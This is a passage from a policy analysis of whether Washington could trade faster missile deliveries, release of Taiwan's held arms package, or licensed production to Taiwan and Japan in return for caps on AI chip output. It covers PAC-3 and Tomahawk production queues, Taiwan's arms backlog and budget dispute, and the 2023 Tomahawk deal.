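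Lockheed Martin makes about 600 to 650 PAC-3 MSEs, the newest Patriot interceptors, each year, and US forces take about half of them. In July 2026 the Pentagon awarded the company a contract worth up to $58.6 billion to reach 2,000 a year by 2030. Suppliers are expanding too. Boeing has a contract to make more of the seekers that guide the missile, according to *Boeing to accelerate PAC-3 MSE seeker output* (Australian Defence Magazine, 2026). *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production* (Giangreco, 2026) describes demand that far outpaces supply. The first interceptors from the 2027 budget should arrive in May 2029.

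Congress may not fund enough orders to fill the capacity these contracts pay for. The Pentagon requested 3,203 PAC-3s for fiscal 2027, but CSIS calculates that 2,936 of them depend on a separate spending bill that may not pass. Without that bill, the request falls to 267, fewer than the previous year's 341.

### How long an extra order would wait

If one of the four chip producers ordered more Tomahawks or PAC-3s at the start of 2027 and joined the back of the queue, it would have to wait for the United States to replace its wartime losses and for other governments to receive the missiles they have already ordered.

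For Tomahawk, that means 1,000 American replacements and 775 foreign missiles (400 for Japan, 200 for Australia and 175 for the Netherlands). For PAC-3, it means about 1,500 replacements (the pre-war stock minus what remained in July) and the 1,600 interceptors that John reports were in the allied backlog before the war.

| | Tomahawk | PAC-3 MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles ahead in the queue | 1,775 | 3,100 |
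| Wait at recent output (200 and 600 a year) | 8.9 years | 5.2 years |
| Wait if output climbs evenly to the goal | 3.7 years | 2.5 years |
| Wait if output reached the goal at once (1,000 and 2,000 a year) | 1.8 years | 1.6 years |

The climbing case assumes that PAC-3 output reaches its goal in 2030 and Tomahawk output in 2033, at the end of a seven-year agreement. It probably overstates output over the next two years, because factories are now delivering missiles funded by budgets passed before fiscal 2024. If Tomahawk output instead stays at 200 a year until March 2030 and then jumps to 1,000, the queue clears in the spring of 2031.

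The example overstates the wait by counting Australia's order in full, although some of those missiles have arrived. It understates the wait by much more, because the Pentagon wants bigger stocks than it had before the war. If the Pentagon took all 3,203 of the PAC-3s it has requested, an extra allied order would wait eight years at recent output and about three and a half years in the case where output climbs.

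### Moving existing missiles to a favoured ally

Cancian told the Washington Examiner that few actions could fix the shortage in the near term (*Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years*). Washington can still supply a single ally sooner by sending it missiles that would have gone to someone else.

The Pentagon influences which buyer gets the missiles from each batch. Earlier budget documents showed no THAAD deliveries to US forces between August 2023 and April 2027, but the revised schedules show deliveries throughout 2026. Park infers that the Pentagon put American needs ahead of allied ones this year. It could also give earlier deliveries to an ally that accepted a cap on its AI chip output.

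If Lockheed makes 600 PAC-3 interceptors a year and an ally receives 100 extra from the front of the queue, every other buyer waits two months longer. If US forces keep their half of the output, the other foreign buyers wait four months longer. One of them is Ukraine, which has received about 600 Patriot interceptors and reportedly wants 300 more by this winter, according to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*. Poland already faces late deliveries, and Switzerland threatened to buy a different system after Washington warned that Swiss Patriot deliveries might be delayed.

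Earlier delivery is worth a modest amount of money to the favoured ally. At the US price of $3.9 million each, 100 interceptors cost $390 million, and receiving them five years sooner is worth about $84 million at the 5% discount rate used in the Taiwan example. TSMC would lose that much in just over three days under the cap.

Moving one chip producer up the queue can also make another harder to satisfy. Japan and the Netherlands are waiting for missiles from the same factory, and Washington has reportedly warned Japan of delays to its Tomahawks. At 200 missiles a year, filling Japan's whole order first could delay the Dutch by two years.

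Missiles taken from US stocks could arrive faster still, within weeks or months. Congress has authorised the president to give Taiwan up to $1 billion of weapons a year from these stocks. At US prices that would cover about 250 PAC-3s, or some 30% of the Patriot interceptors the US had left in July. CSIS's *Is the United States Running out of Weapons to Send to Ukraine?* describes how the minimum stock the Pentagon keeps for war plans and training limited earlier transfers.

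American units, especially those in the Pacific, would have fewer interceptors, and the ally might gain less than one would expect from the number of missiles. If US forces would have fired those interceptors to defend Taiwan anyway, the transfer only changes who holds them. The transfer is worth most to a government that doubts the United States would defend it.

Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a company must fill orders that carry a government priority rating before its ordinary commercial orders. A few programmes carry a higher rating that puts them ahead of other military work. Nearly all US missile contracts already have a rating, including those that the Pentagon places for foreign buyers, so a rating can't move a Japanese Tomahawk ahead of an American one on the same production line. The higher rating could help a whole missile programme get scarce parts, but it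 would not add capacity, such as another test stand for rocket motors. Other weapons programmes and civilian customers that use the same suppliers would wait longer.

### Making more missiles

The Pentagon can order weapons before any ally has signed for them. Its Special Defense Acquisition Fund, a revolving fund of a few billion dollars, buys weapons and slow-to-make parts that foreign governments are likely to want. Buying ahead suits a cap negotiation well because Washington could order missiles in 2027, negotiate while the factory builds them, and deliver them soon after the cap takes effect. If the talks failed, US forces or another customer could take the missiles.

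The fund is small for the purpose, since $2 billion buys about 500 PAC-3s, less than a year of current output. If the production line is full, buying ahead also delays deliveries to whichever government orders next.

Larger factories would let the United States supply more weapons to one ally without making another wait longer. The companies that signed expansion agreements with the Pentagon spent 31% more on plant and equipment in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and Lockheed has committed more than $9 billion. American taxpayers bear most of the cost through the purchases that justify the investment. Production of other weapons may also suffer, because several missile programmes need the same rocket motors and electronics.

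The record since 2022 gives reason to doubt the schedules. *Ukraine, the US Defense Industrial Base* compares four munitions and finds that production rose by very different amounts after Russia's invasion. Artillery shells are much simpler than interceptors, yet a shell plant in Mesquite, Texas, which the Army ordered in late 2022, ran into trouble. The Army now plans two production lines there instead of three and does not intend to invest more, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The contractor is finishing the plant with its own money, mainly to serve foreign buyers, so allies can evidently still benefit, but this is not a sound basis for planning a treaty.

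Expansion also depends partly on China. Missile guidance and control systems use rare-earth magnets, and Beijing tightened its export controls on rare earths in April and October 2025. American and allied efforts to build other sources are still at an early stage, according to CSIS's *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?*.

Licensing missile production abroad adds capacity. *Lockheed eyes fresh PAC-3 interceptor production options for Ukraine, Europe* (Sprenger, 2026) reports that Lockheed is considering building PAC-3s in Germany with Diehl, and possibly in Ukraine. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries already builds them in Japan. But a licensed plant takes years to set up and usually needs American parts. Mitsubishi depends on seekers from Boeing, so a shortage holds up both the Japanese and American lines, and seekers sent to Japan aren't available to Lockheed.

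If the United States offers an ally a licence to produce weapons in return for a cap on chip output, the ally's own companies get work that a shipment of missiles would not bring. An economy minister who must explain lost chip orders could point to that work, although rocket motor production won't employ many chip engineers.

### Older and simpler models

Washington could also fill part of an order with older weapons. CSIS estimates that up to 400 PAC-2 interceptors may remain in US stocks. There may also be as many as 800 ATACMS missiles, which have a range of 300 kilometres and which the Precision Strike Missile replaces. An ally would get these older weapons sooner than the new models, and few US units would need them as long as replacements kept arriving. Ukraine would lose the most, because it uses both types.

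The substitutes are less capable. A 300-kilometre missile fired from Taiwan's west coast can reach the Chinese coast but cannot reach many of the bases farther inland. Lockheed's new PAC-3 ACE should cost about half as much as the MSE, but Lockheed designed it for relatively simple threats. It has a weaker motor and destroys targets with an explosive warhead instead of by hitting them directly. An ally that wanted protection from Chinese or North Korean ballistic missiles would value it much less than the MSE.

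### Whether the shortage will last

An American negotiator could argue that none of this matters much, because agreeing on a cap would take years and the new factories would be running by then. This is plausible for PAC-3. The contract is in place, and even if output stayed at 600 a year through 2028 and then jumped to 2,000, the queue in the example would clear around the end of 2029. If a cap took effect in 2031, interceptors might be fairly plentiful by then.

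But advocates of a cap want it much sooner than that. Demand may also grow with supply. Park expects the Pentagon to need several more years after stocks recover to reach the levels its planners want. Gulf states that fired their own interceptors at Iranian missiles are buying more, and a second round of fighting with Iran would deplete stocks again and restart the recovery.

If the shortage ends, the offer loses most of its value. An ally that moves from the back of the queue to the front gains about five years if production is 600 PAC-3s a year, but only about a year and a half if it is 2,000. Early delivery is worth most to an ally when it is hardest on the United States and its other customers, and a negotiator who waits for production to rise will have less to offer.

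Some weapons are easier to supply even now. The Pentagon plans to field about 340,000 small drones by the end of 2027. Anduril, an American arms company, is due to deliver its first 1,000 ground-launched Barracuda-500M cruise missiles in 2027, and the wider programme's target is 10,000 cheap ground-launched missiles by the start of 2030. The LUCAS attack drone, which the United States copied from an Iranian design, flies about 500 miles and costs $55,000 according to CSIS's latest figure, but its warhead weighs only 40 pounds. The first deliveries will go mostly to US forces, but production on this scale could supply an ally within a couple of years.

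Washington can't ask much in return for weapons like the Barracuda-500, because allies can make or buy similar ones themselves. Taiwan's state weapons developer announced in 2025 that it would build its own version at home.

Anti-ship missiles, the core of a coastal defence, are a more valuable offer. US forces fired few or none at Iran, so the war left those stocks largely intact. But CSIS expects them to run down quickly in a war with China, so American commanders have a strong reason to keep what they have. An ally would do better to order newly built missiles. It would compete with the US Navy's future purchases, but it wouldn't have to wait for the Navy to replace missiles fired at Iran.

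## Taiwan: the undelivered weapons and the held package

Taiwan is waiting for weapons from 30 American sales. Some are nearly ready to ship, while others still lack a signed contract or money from Taiwan's legislature. Washington could speed up a few of them. The held $14 billion package is different because President Trump could notify Congress of it at any time. He has said he is using it to bargain with China.

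### What the $30 billion figure counts

The $30.16 billion backlog figure for the end of October 2026 comes from Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University. The project counts a sale at its full notified value until the last item has arrived (O'Connor, Gomez and Chaturvedi, 2026, *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, February 2026 Update*). The F-16 sale therefore still counts for $8 billion, although Taiwan had five of the 66 jets by mid-November (Wu and Lai, 2026, *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet*). Partly delivered sales make up more than $12 billion of the total.

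The notified values are also ceilings. Taiwan's contract for its newest HIMARS order is worth $3.92 billion, against $4.05 billion in the notification. The gap is wider for a large drone order. Washington notified it at $1.1 billion, and Taiwan issued a contract for $876 million, though that seems to cover only the drones. The list leaves out spare parts and maintenance because nobody outside government can track their delivery.

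The backlog grew by $440 million in October without any new sale, because O'Connor and colleagues put back two sales of Stingers, which are shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. The project had removed the sales in December 2025 because Taiwan's defence ministry had estimated that the missiles would arrive by then, but they had not. The ministry now expects all 500 by the end of 2026. An optimistic delivery date makes the baseline look better than it is, so such estimates call for caution when pricing an offer.

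The backlog began before the current hold. It was $21.95 billion in November 2024, and the Cato Institute's *Taiwan Arms Backlog, November 2024 Update* attributes $15.7 billion of that to sales from Trump's first term. It reached about $32 billion when Washington notified Congress of a record package in December 2025, then fell below $30 billion after the last of Taiwan's 108 Abrams tanks arrived in spring 2026.

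### The largest sales

The F-16s, the HIMARS order from December 2025 and a set of Paladin self-propelled howitzers account for 53% of the backlog. These three and the six other sales in the table make up almost three-quarters of the total.

| Weapon and notified value | Notified | Status in autumn 2026 | Expected delivery | Main cause of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 F-16 Block 70 fighters, $8.0 billion | August 2019 | Five delivered | No firm date for the rest | Technical problems, US production |
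| 82 HIMARS launchers with missiles, $4.05 billion | December 2025 | Under contract since April 2026 | By December 2032 | US production |
| 60 Paladin howitzers, $4.03 billion | December 2025 | Taiwan authorised the money in May 2026 | From 2030 | US production |
| Harpoon coastal defence system, $2.37 billion | October 2020 | A few launchers delivered, 100 missiles due by the end of 2026 | Probably by mid-2028 | US production |
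| About 2,000 ALTIUS drones, $1.1 billion | December 2025 | LOA signed in August 2026 | Late 2026 to 2033 | Late signature |
| Tactical Mission Network, $1.01 billion | December 2025 | An opposition budget bill left it out | No date | Taiwan's budget dispute |
| SLAM-ER air-launched missiles, $1.01 billion | October 2020 | Apparently no LOA as of December 2025 | No date | Unsigned contract |
| Mk 48 torpedoes, two sales, $430 million | June 2017 and May 2020 | Behind schedule | Mostly from 2027 | US production |
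| AGM-154C glide weapons, $186 million | June 2017 | Behind schedule | 2027 or 2028 | US production |

Taiwan's defence ministry regards only the F-16s, the torpedoes and the AGM-154Cs as late. In October it told the legislature that the other 21 sales were on schedule. A howitzer order can count as on schedule even if no howitzers arrive before 2030. An American promise to keep to the schedule would therefore give Taiwan nothing beyond what it already expects.

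### Why the weapons have not arrived

The most common cause of the delays is slow American production. The Paladins are in a production queue, and the AGM-154Cs will have taken about a decade to reach Taiwan. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs a Taiwanese policy institute, told Wu and Lai that long-range missiles were short because American factories could not make so many in a short time, not for political reasons.

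HIMARS shows that one sale can have both fast and slow parts. Gomez and O'Connor's *Taiwan Arms Sale Backlog, December 2025 Update* lists an earlier order of launchers as the only one of 14 sales that the ministry considered ahead of schedule. But a $439 million contract for Taiwan's ATACMS missiles, which the US Army placed in July 2026, is due for completion in February 2031. Launchers that arrive early would be worth much less to Taiwan without these missiles.

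Technical problems have slowed the F-16s. Lockheed Martin ran into trouble during flight tests, and the first two jets to set out spent most of September in Hawaii after turning back from the next leg of the journey. The first aircraft were also due to arrive without their built-in electronic warfare system, which its manufacturer, L3Harris, had not finished. Smaller weapons have had problems too. Several Switchblade attack drones crashed during training in Taiwan in August, and a batch of ALTIUS drones came without chargers because the chargers contained Chinese components.

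Other sales stall at the LOA, before production can begin. The two governments failed for years to agree on the cost and schedule for the SLAM-ER missiles. Taiwan caused part of the Stinger delay. Its navy was close to a contract for 250 missiles when the army asked for its own, and the negotiations had to start again. Supply shortages during the pandemic then slowed production, and the project eventually drew two official letters of protest.

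#### Taiwan's special defence budget

The remaining cause is a dispute in Taipei over funding. In November 2025 President Lai Ching-te proposed a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion ($40 billion), separate from the annual one and spread over several years. Taiwan Security Monitor reported that Lai also wants defence spending to reach 5% of GDP by 2030. But the opposition parties together control the legislature. The smaller one, the Taiwan People's Party, proposed a narrower bill that would pay for most of the December 2025 sales but not the Tactical Mission Network. In March the larger one, the Kuomintang, proposed only NT$380 billion.

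Taiwan nearly lost some of its contracts because of the delay. The offers for the Paladins and two types of anti-tank missile were due to expire on 15 March, and Taipei could not sign them without approved funding. If an offer expires, its replacement may have a higher price. In February, 37 members of the US Congress from both parties wrote to the leaders of Taiwan's legislature to express concern.

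On 8 May the legislature passed a compromise that allows spending of up to NT$780 billion, only on American weapons. That is about 60% of what Lai had asked for. It sets aside NT$300 billion for the sales notified in December. The legislature approved the first payment on 29 May, days before the HIMARS instalment was due. Lai's party complained that the act left out weapons made in Taiwan, including the Strong Bow anti-missile system. Any deal that capped TSMC's output would probably go before the same legislature.

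### Which delays Washington could shorten

Washington has the most influence over its own production queue, and it has already used that influence to help Taiwan. In March 2026 the head of the Pentagon's arms sales agency told a House hearing that Taiwan had priority over Saudi Arabia for the Harpoon coastal system. That was a real concession, but Taipei gave nothing in return, so a negotiator could not now present it as payment for a cap on AI chip production.

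Five of the sales in the table, worth about $11 billion, are held up mainly by American production. Delivering them all two years sooner would be worth a little under $1 billion to Taiwan, by the method used earlier for the HIMARS order. TSMC would lose that much in little more than a month under the cap in the worked example.

The torpedoes might be worth far more than this method suggests. Taiwan is testing its first home-built submarine, the Hai Kun, whose systems fit the Mk 48 but not European or Japanese torpedoes. Taiwanese media reported in July that the defence ministry was considering borrowing some Mk 48s from the US Navy. A loan of a few dozen would cost Washington little and would let Taiwan arm a submarine it has already paid for. The loan might be the best bargain in the backlog, but it would still be a small payment for a limit on TSMC.

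American officials could also settle the SLAM-ER terms within months if they made it a priority, but Taiwan would then still have to wait for production. Engineers and spare parts could help with the F-16s. Defence Minister Wellington Koo suggested in September that Taiwan might get extra technical support or a longer warranty as compensation for the delay. Washington can do least about the budget dispute. It could offer loans or grants, but only Taiwan's legislature decides what Taiwan spends.

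### How the held package stalled

The held package is mostly air defence. Press reports from early 2026 describe Patriot batteries, PAC-3 MSE interceptors, new radars and a command system to connect them. These would be part of "T-Dome", the air-defence network Lai's government wants to build. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) also lists anti-drone weapons.

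Congress informally cleared the package in January 2026, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*. Informal clearance means that senior members of the foreign affairs committees raised no objection when the administration consulted them. The White House normally sends the formal notification soon afterwards, but it has not yet sent this one.

Chinese leader Xi Jinping spoke to Trump by phone on 4 February, and Beijing then urged Washington to handle arms sales to Taiwan with "prudence". Trump said he was talking to Xi about the sales and would decide soon. The White House quickly added that its policy had not changed.

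Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May, and Xi warned that the Taiwan issue could lead to conflict. Afterwards Trump told Fox News that he was holding back the package, which he called a "very good negotiating chip". He said he would speak to Lai before deciding, but by the end of the month he had reportedly dropped the idea. No US president has spoken to a sitting Taiwanese leader since 1979.

Officials gave conflicting explanations for the delay. Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, told senators that Washington was delaying some foreign sales to keep enough munitions for the war with Iran (KTVU, 2026, *US still planning on $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan, officials say*). Taipei replied that nobody had told it of a pause. Reuters' *US arms sales to Taiwan unrelated to Iran war, source says* (2026) then quoted a source who denied any connection with the war, and a few days later Defense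 Secretary Pete Hegseth also said that munitions stocks were not the reason.

In June, Taiwan's envoy in Washington still expected the package to go ahead (Dang, *Taipei envoy sees US$14 billion arms package moving ahead under Trump*, 2026). Pressure for and against the package grew before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. Four Republican members of Congress asked the administration to release more than $15 billion in stalled security assistance for Taiwan. Palmer Luckey, a founder of the arms company Anduril, raised the package with Trump in person. Beijing reportedly threatened to cancel the visit if Washington approved new sales.

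Neither government mentioned arms sales in its account of the September meeting. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said the day before that the package was still under review, as officials weighed Taiwan's needs against American stockpiles and production. The US ambassador to China later revealed that Trump had also offered to sell American arms to China, which O'Connor and colleagues think was probably a gaffe.

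Officials in Taipei had suggested that Washington could split the package into smaller sales to soften Beijing's reaction. Koo told the legislature in October that he had no information about such a plan, according to Reuters' *Taiwan says it has not heard new US arms sales will be* (2026). The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Reuters' *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election* (2026) reported that the package was still stalled. Congress can object to a sale, but the administration has to send the formal notification.

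Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Xi told Trump that the United States must keep "doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid "great turbulence". The Chinese account did not mention arms sales (AsiaOne, 2026, *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan*). It reported Trump as saying that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence (Outlook India, 2026, *Trump Xi Taiwan*), which is a long-standing American position and weaker than the outright opposition Xi wants. The two are due to meet again at the G20 summit in December. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said after the September meeting that he could not imagine the held arms package going ahead before early 2027.

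### What US law already promises Taiwan

The United States ended formal relations with Taiwan in 1979, when it recognised the government in Beijing. Congress responded with the Taiwan Relations Act, which directs the US government to make available the weapons and services that Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability". The president and Congress decide what that requires. The act sets no quantities or deadlines, so a president can hold a package without clearly breaking the law.

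In a joint communiqué with Beijing in August 1982, the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. President Reagan privately tied this reduction to China's commitment to a peaceful settlement and gave Taipei promises now known as the Six Assurances. They include statements that Washington has not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales or to consult Beijing about them. Congress has never made the assurances binding law, and Trump dismissed them after the May summit. Beijing relies on the communiqué. *Trump-Xi meeting could put Taiwan arms sales in focus* (The News International, 2026) reports that Reuters' sources expected Xi to cite it in September when asking Trump to halt new sales.

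The act makes it awkward for an American negotiator to offer to release the held package in return for an output cap, because US law already directs Washington to provide these weapons. Taipei could reasonably reply that it owes no concession for them. Taiwan also pays for the weapons in full, so the United States would be giving only permission to buy them.

The value of that permission depends on what Taipei thinks would happen without a deal. Suppose Taiwan values the package at twice its $14 billion price, so receiving it would leave Taiwan $14 billion better off. If Taipei sees an 80% chance that Washington will release the package anyway, a promise of release adds only 20% of that gain, or $2.8 billion. If it sees a 20% chance, the promise adds $11.2 billion. Even the larger figure covers little more than one year of TSMC's lost profit in the worked example, and it has not been discounted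 for the years Taiwan would wait for delivery.

A president could therefore make the package seem more valuable by holding it longer, since Taipei would gradually lose hope of getting it without giving anything in return. But Taipei would also trust American promises less, including the promise to deliver once TSMC had cut its output. The German Marshall Fund counts the current hold as the fourth major disruption in 21 years, after pauses in 2005–2006, 2007–2008 and 2011–2015. Taipei has some reason to wait, because sales resumed after each of the earlier pauses.

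### The case for the hold and the case against it

The administration says its policy towards Taiwan has not changed. It can point to the $11 billion of arms that Trump approved in December 2025, the largest package ever, and to the jets, drones and missiles that have kept arriving during the hold. Holding the new package has also helped preserve a fragile trade truce with Beijing. A supporter could add that Taiwan would not receive new Patriot batteries for years in any case, so a delay of some months does it little harm if calmer relations make war less likely.

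The munitions argument is weaker. Notifying Congress of a sale takes no missiles out of American stocks, and the interceptors in Taiwan's package would come from future production. On 30 October the administration notified Congress of a sale to Ukraine of 500 PAC-3 MSE interceptors, the same missile Taiwan is waiting to order. A shortage explains why Taiwan would wait a long time for delivery, but not why Washington lets Ukraine order the missiles and stops Taiwan from doing so. Each month of the hold may also put Taiwan further back in the production queue.

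Critics worry most about what Beijing will learn from the delay. The German Marshall Fund argues that China sees the hold as proof that it has a say in the timing of American arms sales, and that the longer the hold lasts, the angrier China will be when it ends. The Fund also finds that the delay deepens Taiwan's argument over defence spending and makes other Asian allies doubt American commitments. It recommends that the administration start soon with a small part of the package.

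A cap on AI chip production would also require Japan and South Korea to trust a US promise of weapons, and they can see how the US has treated its promise to Taiwan, even though that promise is backed by a statute.

### Selling the same weapons to both sides

Washington has been offering to withhold the held package in its bargaining with Beijing, and it cannot keep that bargain if it also releases the weapons to Taipei in exchange for an output cap. Beijing would see a release as the end of an arrangement for which it had already made concessions, and it could respond by ending the trade truce or restricting rare earths again. New rare earth restrictions could slow production of the interceptors in the package.

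Taipei would have its own reason for caution. TSMC would start losing sales as soon as the cap took effect, but the first Patriot battery might be years away. In the meantime, a president could pause deliveries to win a concession from Beijing. In September Xi was reportedly going to ask Trump to pause deliveries of weapons already sold and halt new sales. Taiwan would probably want some weapons in hand, not just a notification, before TSMC reduced its output.

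The problem gets worse for Taiwan if China joins the cap. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for closer coordination on AI so that it always stays under human control. An agreement to limit both countries' AI chips would need Beijing's consent, and Beijing could demand an end to US arms sales to Taiwan in return. Taiwan would then lose both chip revenue and weapons. Its government has good reason to oppose an American-Chinese cap from the start unless Washington rules out that trade, which is roughly what the Six Assurances were meant to do.

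A more hopeful possibility is that Beijing would accept a modest arms sale for the sake of a cap on TSMC's output, particularly if the sale was of defensive weapons and split into small parts. TSMC makes most of the processors that American AI companies use, so a cap would slow China's main competitors in AI. But Beijing could also hope to benefit from the cap and block the sale anyway.

### The 50-50 proposal

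The closest precedent for trading chips for protection is a proposal that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described to the broadcaster NewsNation in September 2025. Lutnick said he had suggested to Taiwan that each country make half of the chips the United States needs. He put Taiwan's share at 95% and asked how the United States could protect the island while relying on it for nearly all its chips. He argued that making half of them itself would give the United States the capacity to act when it had to.

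Lutnick suggested that the United States could defend Taiwan better if it needed the island's factories less, which reverses the silicon shield argument. He offered no specific weapon or security guarantee in return.

Taipei refused within days. On 1 October Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led Taiwan's trade talks, said that her team had never committed to a 50-50 split, had not discussed one in that round and would not agree to one. The opposition also attacked Lutnick's idea, even though it and the government could not agree on a defence budget. The refusal suggests that an explicit link between chips and protection makes a deal harder for any Taiwanese government to accept in public. It doesn't prove that Taipei would reject a real offer of weapons, because Taipei never received one.

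### What the 2026 trade deal settled

Washington then got part of what it wanted through a trade deal instead, announced in January 2026. The United States lowered its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government would provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees. The two sides signed a fuller trade agreement in February. Days later the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that the general rate was based on, but tariffs on chips fall under a separate national-security law.

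The chip provisions reward companies for building in America. While a Taiwanese company is building a US chip plant, it can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the national-security tariff. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company building a plant for 100,000 wafers a year could bring in 250,000 wafers' worth of chips a year tariff-free during construction and 150,000 afterwards.

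The deal did not include a 50-50 split. Lutnick said the aim was to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, and he threatened 100% tariffs on companies that did not build there. Cheng answered in February that moving 40% was impossible because Taiwan had built its network of factories and suppliers over decades.

Taiwan accepted a commercial bargain after refusing a strategic one. Tariff relief, unlike weapons, goes to the companies that make the investments. Taiwan's government could also defend the deal as an expansion abroad that left the most advanced production at home. An American negotiator might therefore do better to offer some tariff relief in return for a cap, with weapons as a supplement.

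### Moving production and limiting it

Relocation and an output cap would affect Taiwan differently. When TSMC moves production to Arizona, it still owns the plant and keeps most of the profit, but Taiwan loses jobs, supplier orders and perhaps some protection. The world's supply of AI chips stays the same or grows. Under a cap, the factories stay in Taiwan but make fewer AI chips, and TSMC loses the profit on the lost output unless prices rise.

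The trade deal works against a cap because a company's duty-free allowance grows with each plant it builds in America. A government that wanted fewer AI chips would have to change that rule or exempt AI chips from it. The cap would also have to cover American plants, and the states that host them would object. But each plant that opens in Arizona puts more of the world's output under direct US legal control and makes Taipei's consent slightly less important.

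Taipei would probably judge a cap with the 50-50 proposal in mind. If the cap applied only to factories in Taiwan while TSMC kept expanding in Arizona, the American share would rise each year, and Washington would end up with the split Lutnick proposed. A cap on TSMC's total output worldwide would avoid part of this problem. But the company could still close lines in Taiwan to make room for new ones in America, so Taipei might also ask for a guaranteed minimum share of production at home.

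## Japan: the Tomahawk purchase

In 2023 Japan asked Washington to deliver Tomahawk missiles a year sooner than planned. Washington agreed, and Japan made no known concession in return. In 2026 the war with Iran put the rest of the order in doubt, just as Japan's own long-range missiles were entering service. Faster delivery is therefore probably worth less to Japan now than it was in 2023, though it is still the obvious thing to offer Tokyo in return for a cap on AI chip production that would reduce its chip equipment makers' sales.

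### Why Japan wanted a 1,600-kilometre missile

Japan's territory stretches about 3,000 kilometres from north to south and about as far from east to west, and its southwestern islands lie close to Taiwan. Until recently, the anti-ship missiles of Japan's military, the Self-Defense Forces, had a range of only about 200 kilometres, so a unit trying to stop a landing would have come within range of the invader's weapons. In 2017 Japan decided to acquire "stand-off" missiles, which can be fired from farther away.

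In December 2022 the government adopted a strategy that also provides for "counterstrike", meaning strikes on targets in an attacker's territory, such as missile launch sites, to prevent further attacks on Japan. *Japan signs $2.8 billion deals for long-range missile development* (Yamaguchi, 2023) described this as a preemptive strike capability. The government rejects that description. In March 2026 Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi repeated that Japan would use the missiles only after an armed attack (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Friday, March 13, 2026*, 2026). The disagreement is partly about when an attack starts. Japanese governments have long held that it can start once the enemy has begun to launch, before the first missile lands.

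A Tomahawk fired from Japanese waters can reach all of North Korea and the naval bases on the east coasts of China and Russia. But it flies slower than sound and might need an hour or more to reach North Korea (BNN Bloomberg, *Japan Moves Up Tomahawk Missile Purchase Due to Security Worries*, 2023), so a mobile launcher could fire and drive away before the missile arrived. The Tomahawk is better suited to ports, airfields and other fixed targets.

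Washington had its own reasons to approve the sale. After a treaty banning American and Russian ground-launched missiles of this range ended in 2019, US and Japanese officials discussed basing American ones in Japan, but winning over local governments looked too difficult. The Diplomat's *Japan Will Get Its Tomahawk Missiles a Year Early* (2023) infers that the United States wanted Japan to own the missiles instead. That may help explain why Washington released a restricted system without stating any demand beyond payment.

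### What Japan agreed to buy

The letter of offer and acceptance that Japan and the United States signed on 18 January 2024 was worth about ¥254 billion ($1.7 billion), according to Naval News' *Japan Inks $1.7 Billion Contract with the US for 400 Tomahawks* (2024). Up to 400 missiles account for ¥169.4 billion of that, and launch computers and other ship equipment for the remaining ¥84.7 billion. Press reports often give a higher figure of $2.35 billion, which was the estimate Congress received in November 2023 in the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Japan* (2023).

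Half of the missiles are Block V, the current model, and half are the older Block IV. The order also includes 14 weapon control systems, training and spare parts (USNI News, *Japan Signs Deal for 400 Tomahawk Land Attack Missiles*, 2024). Deliveries run from Japan's fiscal 2025 through fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028.

Each missile costs about ¥424 million ($2.8 million) before support. Shimbun Akahata's *トマホーク１発７億円超* (2026) puts the missiles' lifetime cost at ¥279.1 billion, or roughly ¥700 million each, and complains that Japan is paying twice the American unit price. The newspaper belongs to the Japanese Communist Party, which opposes the purchase, but a government that also gave up chip equipment sales to get the same missiles would probably face similar criticism in parliament.

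### The year Japan gained in 2023

Japan had planned to buy 400 Block V Tomahawks for delivery in fiscal 2026 and 2027. In October 2023 the new defence minister, Minoru Kihara, ordered the ministry to build up stand-off weapons faster. According to the Ministry of Defense's *スタンド・オフ・ミサイルの早期整備について* (2023), Japan then negotiated with the United States for earlier delivery and agreed to take some Block IV missiles in place of Block V so that the first could arrive in fiscal 2025. Kihara announced the change in Washington after meeting the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin.

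Japan gave up some quality by switching from Block V to Block IV. Block V has better navigation and more reliable communications, and the US Navy has used it as the basis for a version that can hit moving ships. Kihara said Block IV had similar range and guidance and was good enough to defend Japan. The missiles cost ¥42 billion less than Japan had budgeted, which Naval News attributes to the switch.

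Receiving 200 missiles one year sooner was worth at most ¥4 billion ($27 million) to Japan, by the method used above for Taiwan's HIMARS order. Japan saved about ten times that on the price. It got its first missiles sooner and paid less, but accepted a less advanced model, which suggests that it cared more about having some Tomahawks soon than about having the best ones.

Neither government is known to have set any other condition. Japan came closest to returning the favour in December 2023, when it loosened its arms export rules and quickly approved a shipment of Japanese-made Patriot missiles to replenish American stocks. Yamaguchi (2024), in *Japan buys hundreds of Tomahawk missiles from United States*, reports both the purchase and the shipment but does not link them. The shipment helped the United States far more directly than a limit on chip equipment would have, and the Pentagon would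 probably value similar help even more today.

The 2023 arrangement would be hard to repeat. It worked because US forces had large numbers of Block IV missiles and could spare some. Since then they have fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks at Iran, and they have been upgrading older missiles to the Block V standard for their own use. Japan could again accept an older model, but the Navy now needs the missiles it would be handing over.

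### The first missiles and the first ship

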